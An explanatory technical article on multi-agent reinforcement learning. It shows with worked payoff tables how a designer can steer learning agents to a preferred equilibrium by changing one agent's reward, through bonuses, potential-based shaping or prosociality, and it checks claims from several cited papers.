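# Steering a group of learning agents to a preferred equilibrium through a single agent

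## Why learning agents can settle on the wrong equilibrium

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents share an environment, and each learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The agents may be warehouse robots, self-driving cars, trading programs or players in a card game. Each agent's reward depends on what the others do, so a group can often settle into any of several stable patterns of behaviour, some of them worse for everyone. Game theorists call these patterns equilibria, and they call the question of which one a group reaches "equilibrium selection". A designer who wants the better equilibrium can try to guide every agent. If that is impractical or impossible, the designer can change one agent and rely on the others to adapt to it.

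### Agents, policies and a small game

An agent's policy, which game theory calls a strategy, is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. The usual setting is a Markov game. At each time step, the environment is in some state and every agent picks an action. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions, and a reward function gives each agent a numerical reward. Each agent tries to maximise its total reward over the episode, often with later rewards discounted. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) covers cooperative MARL, in which all agents receive the same reward, while in other games each agent receives its own.

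The smallest useful Markov game has one state and one decision per agent. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in an appendix, where two logistics companies run robots in a shared warehouse. Each company either organises items carefully to optimise its use of space or prioritises speed. In each cell below, the first number is company A's payoff and the second is company B's.

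| | B optimises space | B prioritises speed |
|---|---|---|
| A optimises space | 9, 9 | 3, 6 |
| A prioritises speed | 6, 3 | 5, 5 |

A company that organises carefully on its own earns 3, while its faster neighbour earns 6. Both do best when both organise.

### Learning while the others learn

Suppose that neither company knows the table and each has to find out by playing repeatedly. A standard method is Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate Q(a) of what each action a is worth. After every trial it moves the estimate for the action it took some way towards the reward r that it received:

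Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. (In games with more than one step, the bracket also contains the discounted value of the best action in the next state.) If each company runs this rule on its own and treats the other as part of the environment, the two are doing independent learning.

Company A's estimate for optimising space is then a running average of 9s and 3s, in proportions that depend on company B. When B optimises space 80% of the time, optimising space is worth 7.8 to A on average and speed is worth 5.8. If B learns to optimise space only 20% of the time, the values become 4.2 and 5.2, so speed is now better for A, although nothing about the warehouse has changed. Researchers call this non-stationarity. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states that treating the other agents as part of the environment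 is correct only while their policies are frozen. The convergence proofs for single-agent methods therefore do not carry over when the other agents are learning. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) reports that all known convergence guarantees for MARL cover restricted kinds of game, some of them only games with two agents and two actions.

Independent learning often works better than this suggests. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, found that agents running a common single-agent algorithm separately matched or beat the leading joint methods of the time on a set of video-game combat tasks. In a foraging task that Albrecht and colleagues use as an illustration, two independent learners with six actions each learned faster than one central learner, which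 had to explore all 36 combinations of actions.

According to Amato, the most common alternative is centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). During training, the algorithm can use information that no single agent has, such as the full state or the other agents' policies. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations.

A more direct way to stop the environment from shifting is to let the agents take turns learning. *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this scheme, called sequential learning, in which one agent learns while all the others hold their policies fixed. It removes the non-stationarity but slows training. However, it does not move two companies that both start out prioritising speed to a better equilibrium. With B's policy fixed, A tries optimising space, earns 3 instead of 5 and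 goes back to speed. The same happens when B takes its turn, so the companies stay at (5,5) even though each learned in a stationary environment.

### Two equilibria, one better than the other

An agent's best response is the policy that earns it the most, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which every policy is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by changing its own policy alone.

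Both matched outcomes in the warehouse pass this test. If both companies optimise space, a company that switches to speed drops from 9 to 6. If both prioritise speed, a company that switches to optimising space drops from 5 to 3. The mismatched outcomes fail because either company would gain by switching. At (3,6), for example, company A would gain by moving to speed, and company B would gain by moving to space. In a third equilibrium, each company picks at random with exactly the odds that leave the other indifferent between the two options. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, set such equilibria aside because they are very unstable, as the slightest change in either agent's expectations sends learning towards one of the matched outcomes.

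The outcome (9,9) is payoff-dominant, meaning that both companies earn more there than at the other equilibria. It is also the natural choice for the preferred equilibrium, the one the designer wants the group to reach. The preferred equilibrium need not have the highest task reward, which is the reward for the job that all the agents share. Liu and colleagues mostly study cases where the agents can do the job equally well at several equilibria and the designer prefers one for another reason, such as that it follows a human convention. The designer can then add an intrinsic reward, which is given for behaviour other than the task itself.

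The bad equilibrium can survive even when the agents share a common reward. Suppose each company receives the sum of the two payoffs. The better matched outcome then gives each company 18, (speed, speed) gives 10, and a mismatch gives 9. A company that switches away from (speed, speed) on its own drops from 10 to 9, so (speed, speed) remains an equilibrium. A central planner would pick the outcome worth 18, but independent learners have no one to pick for them, which is why Garrido-Merchán warns against treating a shared-payoff game as a single decision problem when the agents learn separately.

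### How sure a company has to be

Which of the two equilibria will learning find? Let p be the probability that company A assigns to B optimising space. Company A's expected payoffs are:

- optimising space: 9p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 6p
- prioritising speed: 6p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + p

Optimising space is better when 3 + 6p > 5 + p, which means p > 0.4. The value 0.4 is the switching threshold, written p*. Cooperating means taking the action that belongs to the preferred equilibrium. It is the best response when p is above p*, and the other action is the best response when p is below it. The game is symmetric, so B has the same threshold.

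The general formula shows where the number comes from. Write h for the payoff when both cooperate, g for cooperating alone, c for not cooperating while the other does, and m for when neither does. Then

p* = (m − g) / [(m − g) + (h − c)]

An agent loses m − g = 5 − 3 = 2 by being the only one to leave the bad equilibrium, and h − c = 9 − 6 = 3 by being the only one to leave the good one. So p* = 2/(2 + 3) = 2/5. An agent that would lose more by cooperating alone has to be surer that others will cooperate in order to cooperate itself.

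The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced the related idea of risk dominance. In a symmetric game with two actions, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the best response to an opponent who is equally likely to take either action. That opponent has p = 0.5, so the cooperative equilibrium is risk-dominant when p* is below 0.5. A footnote in Peysakhovich and Lerer reverses this inequality. This must be a mistake, because the same footnote equates the risk-dominant equilibrium with the one that learning reaches from more starting points, which is the cooperative equilibrium when p* < 0.5.

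If the other agent in the warehouse is equally likely to choose either action, optimising space has an expected payoff of 6 and optimising speed 5.5. The outcome (9,9) is therefore risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. Albrecht and colleagues explain risk dominance more loosely, as the equilibrium in which agents can guarantee themselves a higher minimum. This gives the right answer in their example, the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In the warehouse it would give the wrong equilibrium, because optimising speed guarantees at least 5, while optimising space guarantees only 3.

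### Basins of attraction, and a harder warehouse

The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. Peysakhovich and Lerer work this out for a simple learner. Each agent starts with a belief about how likely its partner is to cooperate and plays the best response to that belief. It then raises the belief if the partner cooperated and lowers it if not. When both beliefs start above the threshold p*, both agents cooperate, both beliefs rise, and the pair stays at the good equilibrium. When both start below p*, neither agent cooperates, both beliefs fall, and the pair stays at the bad equilibrium. When one belief starts above p* and the other below, the result depends on which agent crosses the threshold first, which in turn depends on the details of the learning rule.

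If a company that optimises space while the other optimises speed earns 0 instead of 3, the mismatched payoffs become (0,6) and (6,0). Both matched outcomes are still equilibria, with payoffs of 9 and 5 per company. The threshold rises to 5/(5 + 3) = 0.625. The risk-dominant equilibrium is now (5,5), because at even odds optimising speed is still worth 5.5 but optimising space is worth 4.5. The shares in the table below assume that every pair of starting beliefs is equally likely.

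| | Original game | Harder game |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff for optimising space alone | 3 | 0 |
| Switching threshold p* | 0.4 | 0.625 |
| Both beliefs above p*: learning leads to (9,9) | 36% | 14% |
| Both beliefs below p*: learning leads to (5,5) | 16% | 39% |
| One on each side: depends on the learning rule | 48% | 47% |

Almost half of the starting points are undecided in either game, and the payoffs can determine which equilibrium they lead to. Suppose company A is 90% confident that B will optimise space, B is only 30% confident about A, and each moves its belief a tenth of the way towards what it has just seen. A begins by optimising space and B by prioritising speed, so A grows less confident and B more. In the original game, the beliefs reach 0.73 and 0.43 after two rounds. Both are above 0.4, so the companies go on to (9,9). In the harder game, A has to keep optimising space for longer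 to win B over. After four rounds the beliefs are 0.59 and 0.54, both under 0.625, and the companies end at (5,5). The starting beliefs and learning rule are the same in both games, which differ only in a payoff that the companies don't receive at either equilibrium.

Q-learners hold no explicit beliefs, but a similar feedback loop acts on their value estimates, as Albrecht and colleagues describe for the Stag Hunt. Early in training the agents act almost randomly, so each soon learns that hunting the stag often yields nothing. Each then hunts it less often, which makes hunting it an even worse choice for the other. Because each agent initially faces a partner who chooses either action with roughly equal probability, risk dominance is a fair guide to which equilibrium such learners reach. Consistent with this, Peysakhovich and Lerer found that agents in grid-world and video-game versions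 of the Stag Hunt coordinated less as the penalty for a failed attempt rose. In those larger games, however, no single threshold determines the outcome, because the basins of attraction also depend on actions that no equilibrium uses and on how easily random exploration finds the cooperative behaviour.

### The question for a designer who can reach one company

Global guidance gives signals, rewards, feedback or payments to all the agents. A targeted intervention changes only one, the targeted agent, to change what the whole group does. The designer might give company A a learned guidance signal, as Liu and colleagues do in pre-strategy intervention (PSI), or make A prosocial, so that its reward also counts what B earns.

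In the warehouse example, Liu and colleagues guide company A towards optimising space and assume that company B best-responds, which brings the pair to (9,9). That assumption would be right in both versions of the game if B knew for certain that A would optimise space, since B would earn 9 by matching A and 6 by prioritising speed. But a learning company responds to what it has seen so far, so B will go on prioritising speed until it expects A to optimise space with a probability above 0.4, or above 0.625 in the harder game. Until then, A earns 3 a round, or 0 in the harder game, when it could earn 5 by going back to speed.

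The original warehouse game is also an easy test for any such method, because two unguided companies that start from even odds would reach (9,9) by themselves. They would not in the harder game, so it is a better test of when a designer who can influence only one company can get the other to follow.

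## Selecting an equilibrium and changing the game

Steering a group to an equilibrium can mean three things. In selection, the designer makes learning more likely to end at an equilibrium that the game already has. In removal, the designer changes the game so that the rival equilibria disappear. In creation, the designer wants an outcome that is not an equilibrium and changes the game until it becomes one. Both warehouse games call only for selection, because (9,9) is already an equilibrium in each. *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019), which studies an outside designer who adjusts the agents' rewards, makes a similar distinction. It uses "equilibrium selection" for the case where the designer must leave the set of equilibria unchanged.

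The difference matters when the designer stops intervening. The group can stay at an equilibrium of the original game without help, because no agent gains by deviating on its own. If the equilibrium existed only because the designer changed the game, some agent may gain by deviating once the change is undone.

### A bonus for one agent

Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and each earns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The designer prefers (A,A) and pays the targeted agent a bonus e whenever it plays A. As in the cases Liu and colleagues study, the two matched outcomes are equally good for the task. The first number in each cell is the targeted agent's payoff.

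| | Other agent plays A | Other agent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted agent plays A | 1 + e, 1 | e, 0 |
| Targeted agent plays B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the targeted agent believes the other will play A with probability p, A is worth p + e to it and B is worth 1 − p. A is better when p > (1 − e)/2, so the bonus lowers the targeted agent's switching threshold from 1/2 to (1 − e)/2. The other agent's threshold stays at 1/2 because its payoffs have not changed.

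At (B,B) the targeted agent earns 1 and would earn e by switching to A. As long as e is below 1, (B,B) remains a strict equilibrium, meaning that any agent that switches alone earns less. A bonus this small therefore only changes how many starting points lead to (B,B). The table uses the belief learners from the warehouse example and again treats all pairs of starting beliefs as equally likely.

| | No bonus | e = 0.4 | e above 1 |
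|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted agent's threshold | 0.5 | 0.3 | none, A is always better |
| Leads surely to (A,A) | 25% | 35% | 100% |
| Leads surely to (B,B) | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| Depends on the learning rule | 50% | 50% | 0% |

With e = 0.4, the 35% is the 0.7 chance that the targeted agent's belief is above 0.3 times the 0.5 chance that the other's is above 0.5. The share of starting points where the outcome depends on the learning rule stays the same, but the bonus changes the outcome for some of them. If the targeted agent starts with A and the other with B, the targeted agent now keeps playing A until its belief falls to 0.3 instead of 0.5, so the other has more time to learn that it is playing A. Suppose both agents move their beliefs by the same small fraction each round. From such a start, the pair reaches (A,A) when p₁ > 0.6(1 − p₂), where p₁ is the targeted agent's starting belief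 and p₂ the other's. Without the bonus, the condition is p₁ > 1 − p₂. Over all starting points, including those where the targeted agent begins with B, the basin of (A,A) grows from 50% to about 74%.

Once e is above 1, the targeted agent earns more from A than from B whatever it expects. The other agent then sees nothing but A, its belief climbs past 1/2, and it switches. Only (A,A) survives, so the same kind of bonus that selects when it is small removes the rival when it is large. (At exactly e = 1, (B,B) is still an equilibrium but no longer a strict one, as the targeted agent would lose nothing by switching.)

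This matters for a claim by Liu and colleagues, who give only the targeted agent the extra reward for the designer's goal. They conclude in a footnote that the group reaches the preferred equilibrium if every agent maximises its own reward. In the matching game, that is true only if the bonus is large enough. When e is below 1, each agent's choice at (B,B) is already the best response to the other's.

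A designer may not have to keep paying a large bonus. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) consider an outside party who cannot change the rules or forbid any action but can promise payments that depend on what the agents do. They point out that this party may never have to pay. In the matching game, the designer could promise the targeted agent 1.1 for playing A while the other plays B. A would then be the targeted agent's better action whatever the other agent did, and once the other agent also played A, the designer would owe nothing. But Monderer and Tennenholtz assume rational agents, who can respond to a promise. A reinforcement learner responds to rewards it has received, so the designer would have to pay for as long as the agents were mismatched.

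### What one agent's reward can create

Now suppose the designer wants the mismatch (A,B), where the targeted agent plays A and the other plays B. No bonus for the targeted agent can make this an equilibrium. The other agent earns 0 there and would earn 1 by switching to A, and the bonus changes neither payoff.

More generally, changing one agent's reward can turn an outcome into an equilibrium only if every other agent is already playing a best response in that outcome. If so, a large enough bonus for the targeted agent's action in that outcome is sufficient. For example, suppose the other agent earns 1 for a match and the targeted agent earns 1 for a mismatch. Neither matched outcome is an equilibrium, since the targeted agent would switch actions. Giving the targeted agent a bonus of more than 1 for playing A makes (A,A) an equilibrium, because A is already the other agent's best response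 to A.

### Potential-based reward shaping

Designers often add rewards to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping, and would rather not change the game by accident. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of extra reward that is safe for a single agent. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state looks. An agent that moves from state s to state s′ receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

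F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the number by which the agent multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Moving to a more promising state earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much. The agent therefore cannot profit by going round in circles to collect bonuses.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to several agents. Their proof adds up the shaping rewards along any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

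[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

All the potentials cancel except the first. The total depends only on where the agent started, so shaping changes the value of all its policies by the same amount. Its best responses therefore stay the same whatever the other agents do, and so does the set of Nash equilibria, whether the designer shapes one agent or all of them. *ARMS* (2026) uses the same step from unchanged best responses to unchanged equilibria for a wider class of reward changes in deterministic environments.

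In a task that ends after N steps, a term γᴺΦ(s_N) is left over at the end. Unless the potential of every terminal state is zero, this term acts as an ordinary bonus for finishing in one state and not another. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, therefore require zero potentials there. They also prove that no other reward based on state transitions is safe in every game. Suppose an agent can reach the same state by two routes, and the shaping rewards on one route add up to Δ more than on the other. Put a task reward of Δ/2 on the route with less shaping. Without shaping the agent prefers that route by Δ/2, and with shaping it prefers the other route by Δ/2. This does not mean that every other bonus does damage in every game. The bonus e is not potential-based, yet both matched outcomes survive it when e is below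 1. (It does move the third equilibrium, in which the agents randomise.)

Shaping can influence which equilibrium a group reaches, even though it leaves all of them in place, because it is equivalent to changing an agent's starting point. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a Q-learner with shaping makes exactly the same updates as an unshaped Q-learner whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s) in each state s. The usual rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between estimates within a state, so the two learners also behave identically. Devlin and Kudenko proved that this still holds when several Q-learners share an environment. The bonus e enlarges the basin of the preferred equilibrium, while a potential leaves the basins unchanged and moves the starting point, possibly from one basin to another. Moving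 one agent's starting point may be enough, because the agent then explores differently and gives the others different experiences to learn from.

This also limits what a potential can do. The agents choose in only one state of the matching game, so a potential adds the same amount to the initial estimates for A and B and doesn't make the agent favour either. It can favour an action only where different actions lead to different states in which the agent will act again. Devlin and Kudenko expected that potentials defined on actions as well as states would also preserve the equilibria, but did not prove it in that paper. Their later paper, *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantee to potentials that change during learning.

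To test the theory, Devlin and Kudenko used a small game with two agents and a shared reward. The first agent first chooses between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, the agents receive 10 if they then choose the same action and −10 if they do not. Taking the safe branch is an equilibrium, and so are the two ways of matching on the risky branch. Devlin and Kudenko trained pairs of Q-learners for 100,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 100 times.

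| Extra reward | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Best outcome (10) 72% of the time |
| Potentials that favour matching | Best outcome 100% of the time |
| Potentials that favour mismatching | Safe outcome (9), best outcome 0% of the time |
| Bonuses that are not potential-based | Mismatch (−10) |

The helpful potentials were 5 for the opening state, 10 for the start of the risky branch, 15 for the state after a match and 0 everywhere else. An agent that has tried each opening move once will have raised its estimate for the risky branch and lowered its estimate for the safe branch before it has seen any task reward. Over a whole episode, the shaping favours neither branch. The discount factor was 1, so an agent that takes the risky branch and matches receives shaping rewards of 5 and 5, then −15 if the episode ends in a state with potential 0, for a total of −5. On the safe branch it receives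 −5, 0 and 0, which gives the same total.

The harmful potentials gave the mismatch state the highest potential, but the agents did not settle there because a mismatch is not an equilibrium. They ended on the safe branch, presumably because the shaping led them into so many penalties that the risky branch came to look bad. A poorly chosen potential can therefore send a group to a worse equilibrium, even one that the potential does not favour. *Coordinating the Crowd* tries to avoid this by having the designer optimise the shaping function instead of fixing it in advance.

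The last row of the table is a case of creation. The agents received 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for reaching the mismatch state, so a mismatch was worth 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 to them, compared with 20 for a match and 9 for the safe branch. (They also received 5 for entering the opening state, which is the same on every path.)

These experiments shaped both agents, so they do not show that shaping one is enough, but they do show how narrow the invariance result is. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats the proof and concludes that the equilibrium remains "stable and unchanged" however many agents the designer shapes. That is true of the set of equilibria, but the group's behaviour can still change completely.

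### Preferred by whom?

In the warehouse and the Stag Hunt, both agents rank the equilibria in the same order, so it hardly matters whose preference the designer adopts, but in other games it does. Suppose two agents want to attend a concert together, and one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. They earn 2 and 1 if both choose Bach, 1 and 2 if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Both matching outcomes are equilibria with a total payoff of 3, so a designer who wants to maximise the total has no reason to prefer either.

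Pareto efficiency does not help choose between the two equilibria either. An outcome is usually called Pareto-efficient if no other outcome makes one agent better off without making another worse off, and both concerts qualify. *Coordinating the Crowd* describes the criterion more strictly, as an outcome that no agent would do better to exchange for any other, and neither concert qualifies. A designer who gives the Bach lover a bonus for choosing Bach makes that equilibrium more likely, but whenever the pair settles on Bach, the other agent earns 1 instead of 2. Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, say that further experiments suggest one shaped agent can guide a pair to a specific equilibrium in games like this, but they give no figures. If they are right, whoever controls the shaped agent can decide which of the two earns more.

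The papers differ in who chooses. Peysakhovich and Lerer take the side of the targeted agent's owner and ask how changing that agent can raise its own long-run payoff. In Monderer and Tennenholtz, the preference belongs to an outsider who is not a player. Liu and colleagues let the designer choose, but require that the additional goal not conflict with the agents' shared task. This avoids a clash over the task itself, but excludes cases like the concert, where there is no shared task reward and someone has to give way.

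### The prisoner's dilemma

A designer can also prefer an outcome that is not an equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each cooperate or defect. Babes and colleagues use these payoffs:

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Targeted agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If an agent expects cooperation with probability p, cooperating yields 3p and defecting yields 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p. Defecting is better by 1 for every p, so there is no switching threshold. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so there is no other to select. Both agents would prefer mutual cooperation, but it has no basin of attraction that a designer could enlarge. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) reports that simple reinforcement learners typically reach outcomes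 that are worse for everyone in even the simplest social dilemmas.

Giving the targeted agent a bonus above 1 for cooperating removes mutual defection as an equilibrium. But the other agent's best response to a cooperator is to defect, so in the new equilibrium the targeted agent cooperates and the other defects. Excluding the bonus, the targeted agent's payoff falls from 1 to 0 and the other's rises from 1 to 4. The total payoff rises from 2 to 4, so a designer who cares about the total would call this an improvement, but the targeted agent's owner would not. Mutual cooperation fails the condition for creating an equilibrium through one agent's reward, because the other agent gains by defecting. In the one-shot game, the designer would have to change both agents' rewards, for example by giving each a bonus above 1 for cooperating.

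The situation changes if the agents play repeatedly and can base their actions on what happened before. As Peysakhovich and Lerer note, repetition can then support mutual cooperation as an equilibrium. Babes and colleagues let each agent remember one round, with a discount factor of 0.9. They looked for strategies that are best responses to themselves after every possible previous round, including rounds that would not normally occur. Of the 16 deterministic strategies, three passed:

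- always defecting
- "grim", which cooperates only if both agents cooperated in the previous round
- "Pavlov", which cooperates if both agents did the same thing in the previous round and defects otherwise.

Two Pavlov players who keep cooperating each earn a discounted total of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. An agent that defects once earns 4, then 1 while both defect, and then returns to cooperation, for a total of 4 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.2, so it does better by cooperating. With a temptation payoff of 5 instead of 4, the total would be 30.2 and defecting would be better, which is why Babes and colleagues say that a cooperative equilibrium of this kind then needs two rounds of memory. Pavlov also recovers from an accidental defection within two rounds, whereas grim players usually go on defecting.

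There is now more than one equilibrium to select from, and a potential can assign different values to different states, which are the possible outcomes of the previous round. Babes and colleagues gave one Q-learner potentials equal to the values of those states under the Pavlov strategy and paired it with an ordinary Q-learner. They ran each pairing 1,000 times, for 40,000 rounds per run, and measured the first agent's average reward over the last 5,000 rounds.

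| First agent | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learner | 1.51 | 2.78 | 2.92 |
| Shaped Q-learner | 2.25 | 2.79 | 2.81 |

Babes and colleagues describe the shaped agent as leading the other to consistent cooperation, with an average reward of around 3 at all percentiles, which somewhat overstates the result at the 25th percentile. Ordinary learners already cooperated most of the time in the median run, and shaping one of them mainly improved the bad runs. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from Pavlov in particular. Ignoring random exploration, the potentials are 30 after a round in which both agents chose the same action and 28 after any other, while the ordinary learners started with estimates of zero. The shaped agent therefore began with much higher estimates in every state, and the experiment does not separate the effect of these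 higher estimates from the effect of the small difference between states.

The result also depends on how fast the two agents learn. In these runs the ordinary learner's learning rate was twice the shaped agent's. Babes and colleagues warn that if the other agent learns too slowly, the shaped agent adapts to it instead of leading it.

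## Changing one agent's reward

The shaping experiment of Babes and colleagues relied on a designer who already knew which strategy the pair should reach. Peysakhovich and Lerer study a reward change that does not require this knowledge. They make one agent prosocial, so that its reward partly consists of its partner's earnings, and prove that two agents in a Stag Hunt then reach the better equilibrium more often.

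### One prosocial agent in a Stag Hunt

The proof covers what they call generalised Stag Hunts. In the letters used earlier for the switching threshold, these are two-action games in which

h > c ≥ m > g

Here cooperating means hunting the stag, and the alternative is foraging for mushrooms. Both agents do best when they hunt together (h). A forager does at least as well next to a hunter (c) as next to another forager (m), and an agent that hunts alone (g) does worst, so the hunter bears all the risk of a mismatch. Both warehouse games have this payoff structure. The example below uses simpler payoffs, in which foraging is worth 1 whatever the partner does.

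| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| Agent forages | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

A selfish agent loses 3 by hunting alone and 1 by foraging alone, so its switching threshold is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. A prosocial agent instead maximises

U = (1 − *a*) × own reward + *a* × partner's reward

where *a* is its level of prosociality. An agent with *a* = 0 is selfish, one with *a* = 0.5 gives both rewards equal weight, and one with *a* = 1 cares only about its partner.

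With *a* = 0.5, joint hunting is worth 2 to the agent, joint foraging is worth 1, and either mismatch is worth −0.5. Hunting alone is now less bad because the agent counts the mushrooms its partner gathers, and foraging while the partner hunts is worse because the agent counts its partner's injury. Both changes favour hunting, so the threshold falls to 0.375.

For any generalised Stag Hunt, the prosocial agent's threshold is

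p* = [(m − g) − *a*(c − g)] / [(m − g) + (h − c)]

This is the earlier formula with *a*(c − g) subtracted from the numerator. Since c is greater than g, the threshold falls as *a* rises. It reaches zero at

*a** = (m − g) / (c − g)

which is at most 1 because c ≥ m. An agent at or above this level hunts however unlikely it thinks its partner is to join in, so its partner eventually learns to hunt too.

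This is most of the proof of Theorem 1 in Peysakhovich and Lerer. The theorem states that the basin of attraction of joint hunting grows with either agent's prosociality, and that if either agent is prosocial enough, learning can only end in joint hunting. The proof also has to rule out new equilibria. Joint hunting gives both agents the highest payoff in the table, so it remains an equilibrium at every level of *a*. A mismatch never becomes one, because an agent that forages while the other hunts would always rather hunt, whether it is selfish or prosocial. A prosocial reward can therefore only enlarge the basin of joint hunting or remove joint foraging as an equilibrium.

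### How much one agent adds

The first three rows of the table below divide the starting beliefs in the example game, as in the earlier tables. The last two rows also assign the undecided cases, again for agents that learn at the same slow rate. Prosocial agents have *a* = 0.5.

| | Both selfish | One prosocial | Both prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads surely to joint hunting | 6.25% | 15.6% | 39.1% |
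| Leads surely to joint foraging | 56.25% | 28.1% | 14.1% |
| Depends on the learning rule | 37.5% | 56.25% | 46.9% |
| Whole basin of joint hunting | 8% | 31% | 78% |
| The same if hunting alone pays 0 instead of −2 | 50% | 79% | 92% |

One prosocial agent almost quadruples the basin in the example game, but two enlarge it far more. When the reward for hunting alone is 0, the first prosocial agent accounts for most of the improvement. How much a designer loses by changing only one agent's reward therefore depends on how heavily the game penalizes hunting alone.

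Suppose each agent initially thinks the other will hunt with probability 0.5. The prosocial agent hunts, because 0.5 is above its threshold of 0.375, and its selfish partner forages, because its threshold is 0.75. By the time the partner's estimate rose to 0.75, the prosocial agent's would have fallen to 0.25. The prosocial agent therefore stops hunting before its partner starts, and both end up foraging. With *a* above 2/3, it would have kept hunting long enough for its partner to join. If both agents had *a* = 0.5, they would both have hunted from the first round.

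In the harder warehouse game, two selfish companies that start from even odds end up at (5,5), but making one of them prosocial is enough to bring the pair to (9,9). With *a* = 0.5, company A's threshold falls from 0.625 to 0.25. Company B switches when its belief rises from 0.5 to 0.625. By then A's belief has fallen only to 0.375, which is above its new threshold, so A is still optimising space.

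### When the theorem gives a guarantee

In the example game, foraging gives a reward of 1 whatever the partner does. That makes c equal to m, so *a** is 1 and only an agent that ignores its own reward is sure to bring its partner to joint hunting. An agent with *a* = 0.5 makes that outcome more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Even at *a* = 1 there is a small exception, because an agent that is certain its partner will forage has no reason to prefer either action when the partner gets 1 in both cases. This is presumably why the theorem refers to an "interior" attractor, which excludes starting points where an agent is certain.

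In the harder warehouse game *a** is 5/6, and in the original one it is 2/3. Both are above 0.5, the highest level Peysakhovich and Lerer use in their experiments. They warn that an agent with *a* close to 1 may learn behaviour that is bad for itself and for the pair. At *a* = 5/6, an agent would give up 5 of its own reward to bring its partner 1. With *a* at or below 0.5, an agent accepts a loss only if its partner gains at least as much as it loses. By the same reasoning, *a* = 0.5 gives a guarantee exactly when g + c is at least 2m, which means that one agent hunting alone does not lower the pair's total, though in most games properly called Stag Hunts it does.

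A corollary extends the theorem to symmetric games with more than two actions. It requires that every pair of actions forms a generalised Stag Hunt and that the only equilibria without randomisation are those in which both agents choose the same action. If either agent is prosocial enough, learning can then end only at the best of these equilibria. Suppose both agents are at a worse one. If the prosocial agent switches to a better action, its partner earns at least as much as before and can earn still more by following. An agent that gives enough weight to its partner's reward will therefore switch first, as long as the switch strictly increases that reward.

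The appendix makes the stronger claim that the better action is the prosocial agent's best choice whatever its partner does. This doesn't follow from comparing actions two at a time, because the partner may be playing a third action. But the argument about equilibria doesn't depend on that claim.

### Experiments in a matrix, on grids and in Pong

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested three kinds of pair: two selfish agents, one selfish agent and one with *a* = 0.5, and two agents with *a* = 0.5. All the agents learned by policy gradient, which adjusts the probabilities of an agent's actions to increase its expected reward.

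They began with the matrix game above and varied the payoff for hunting alone. Pairs of selfish agents did badly when that payoff was low. One prosocial agent made joint hunting more likely but did not ensure it, and Peysakhovich and Lerer describe one as almost as effective as two. The basins calculated above agree with this when hunting alone costs little, but not when it pays −2. Their learners had no explicit beliefs, however, so the percentages need not match. (They also ran games with five players, where a single prosocial agent sometimes made little difference.)

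Three further games took place on a 5 × 5 grid, which the agents saw as raw pixels:

- In the Markov Stag Hunt, a plant is worth 1 point. Two agents that step on the stag together earn 5 each, while one that does so alone loses points. The stag moves towards whichever agent is closest.
- In Harvest, a young plant gives 1 point to the agent that picks it, and a mature plant gives 2 points to both agents. The agents therefore do better by waiting, but either can lose its nerve and pick early.
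- In Escalation, both agents earn 1 point each time they step together onto a marked square. If one of them breaks the streak, the other pays a penalty that grows with the streak's length.

The fourth game, Escalation Pong, adapts Escalation to the Atari game Pong. Both agents earn 1 whenever either hits the ball, and when one misses, the other loses an amount proportional to the number of hits so far. Training took 200,000 episodes for the first two grid games, 500,000 for Escalation, and 380,000 games for Escalation Pong.

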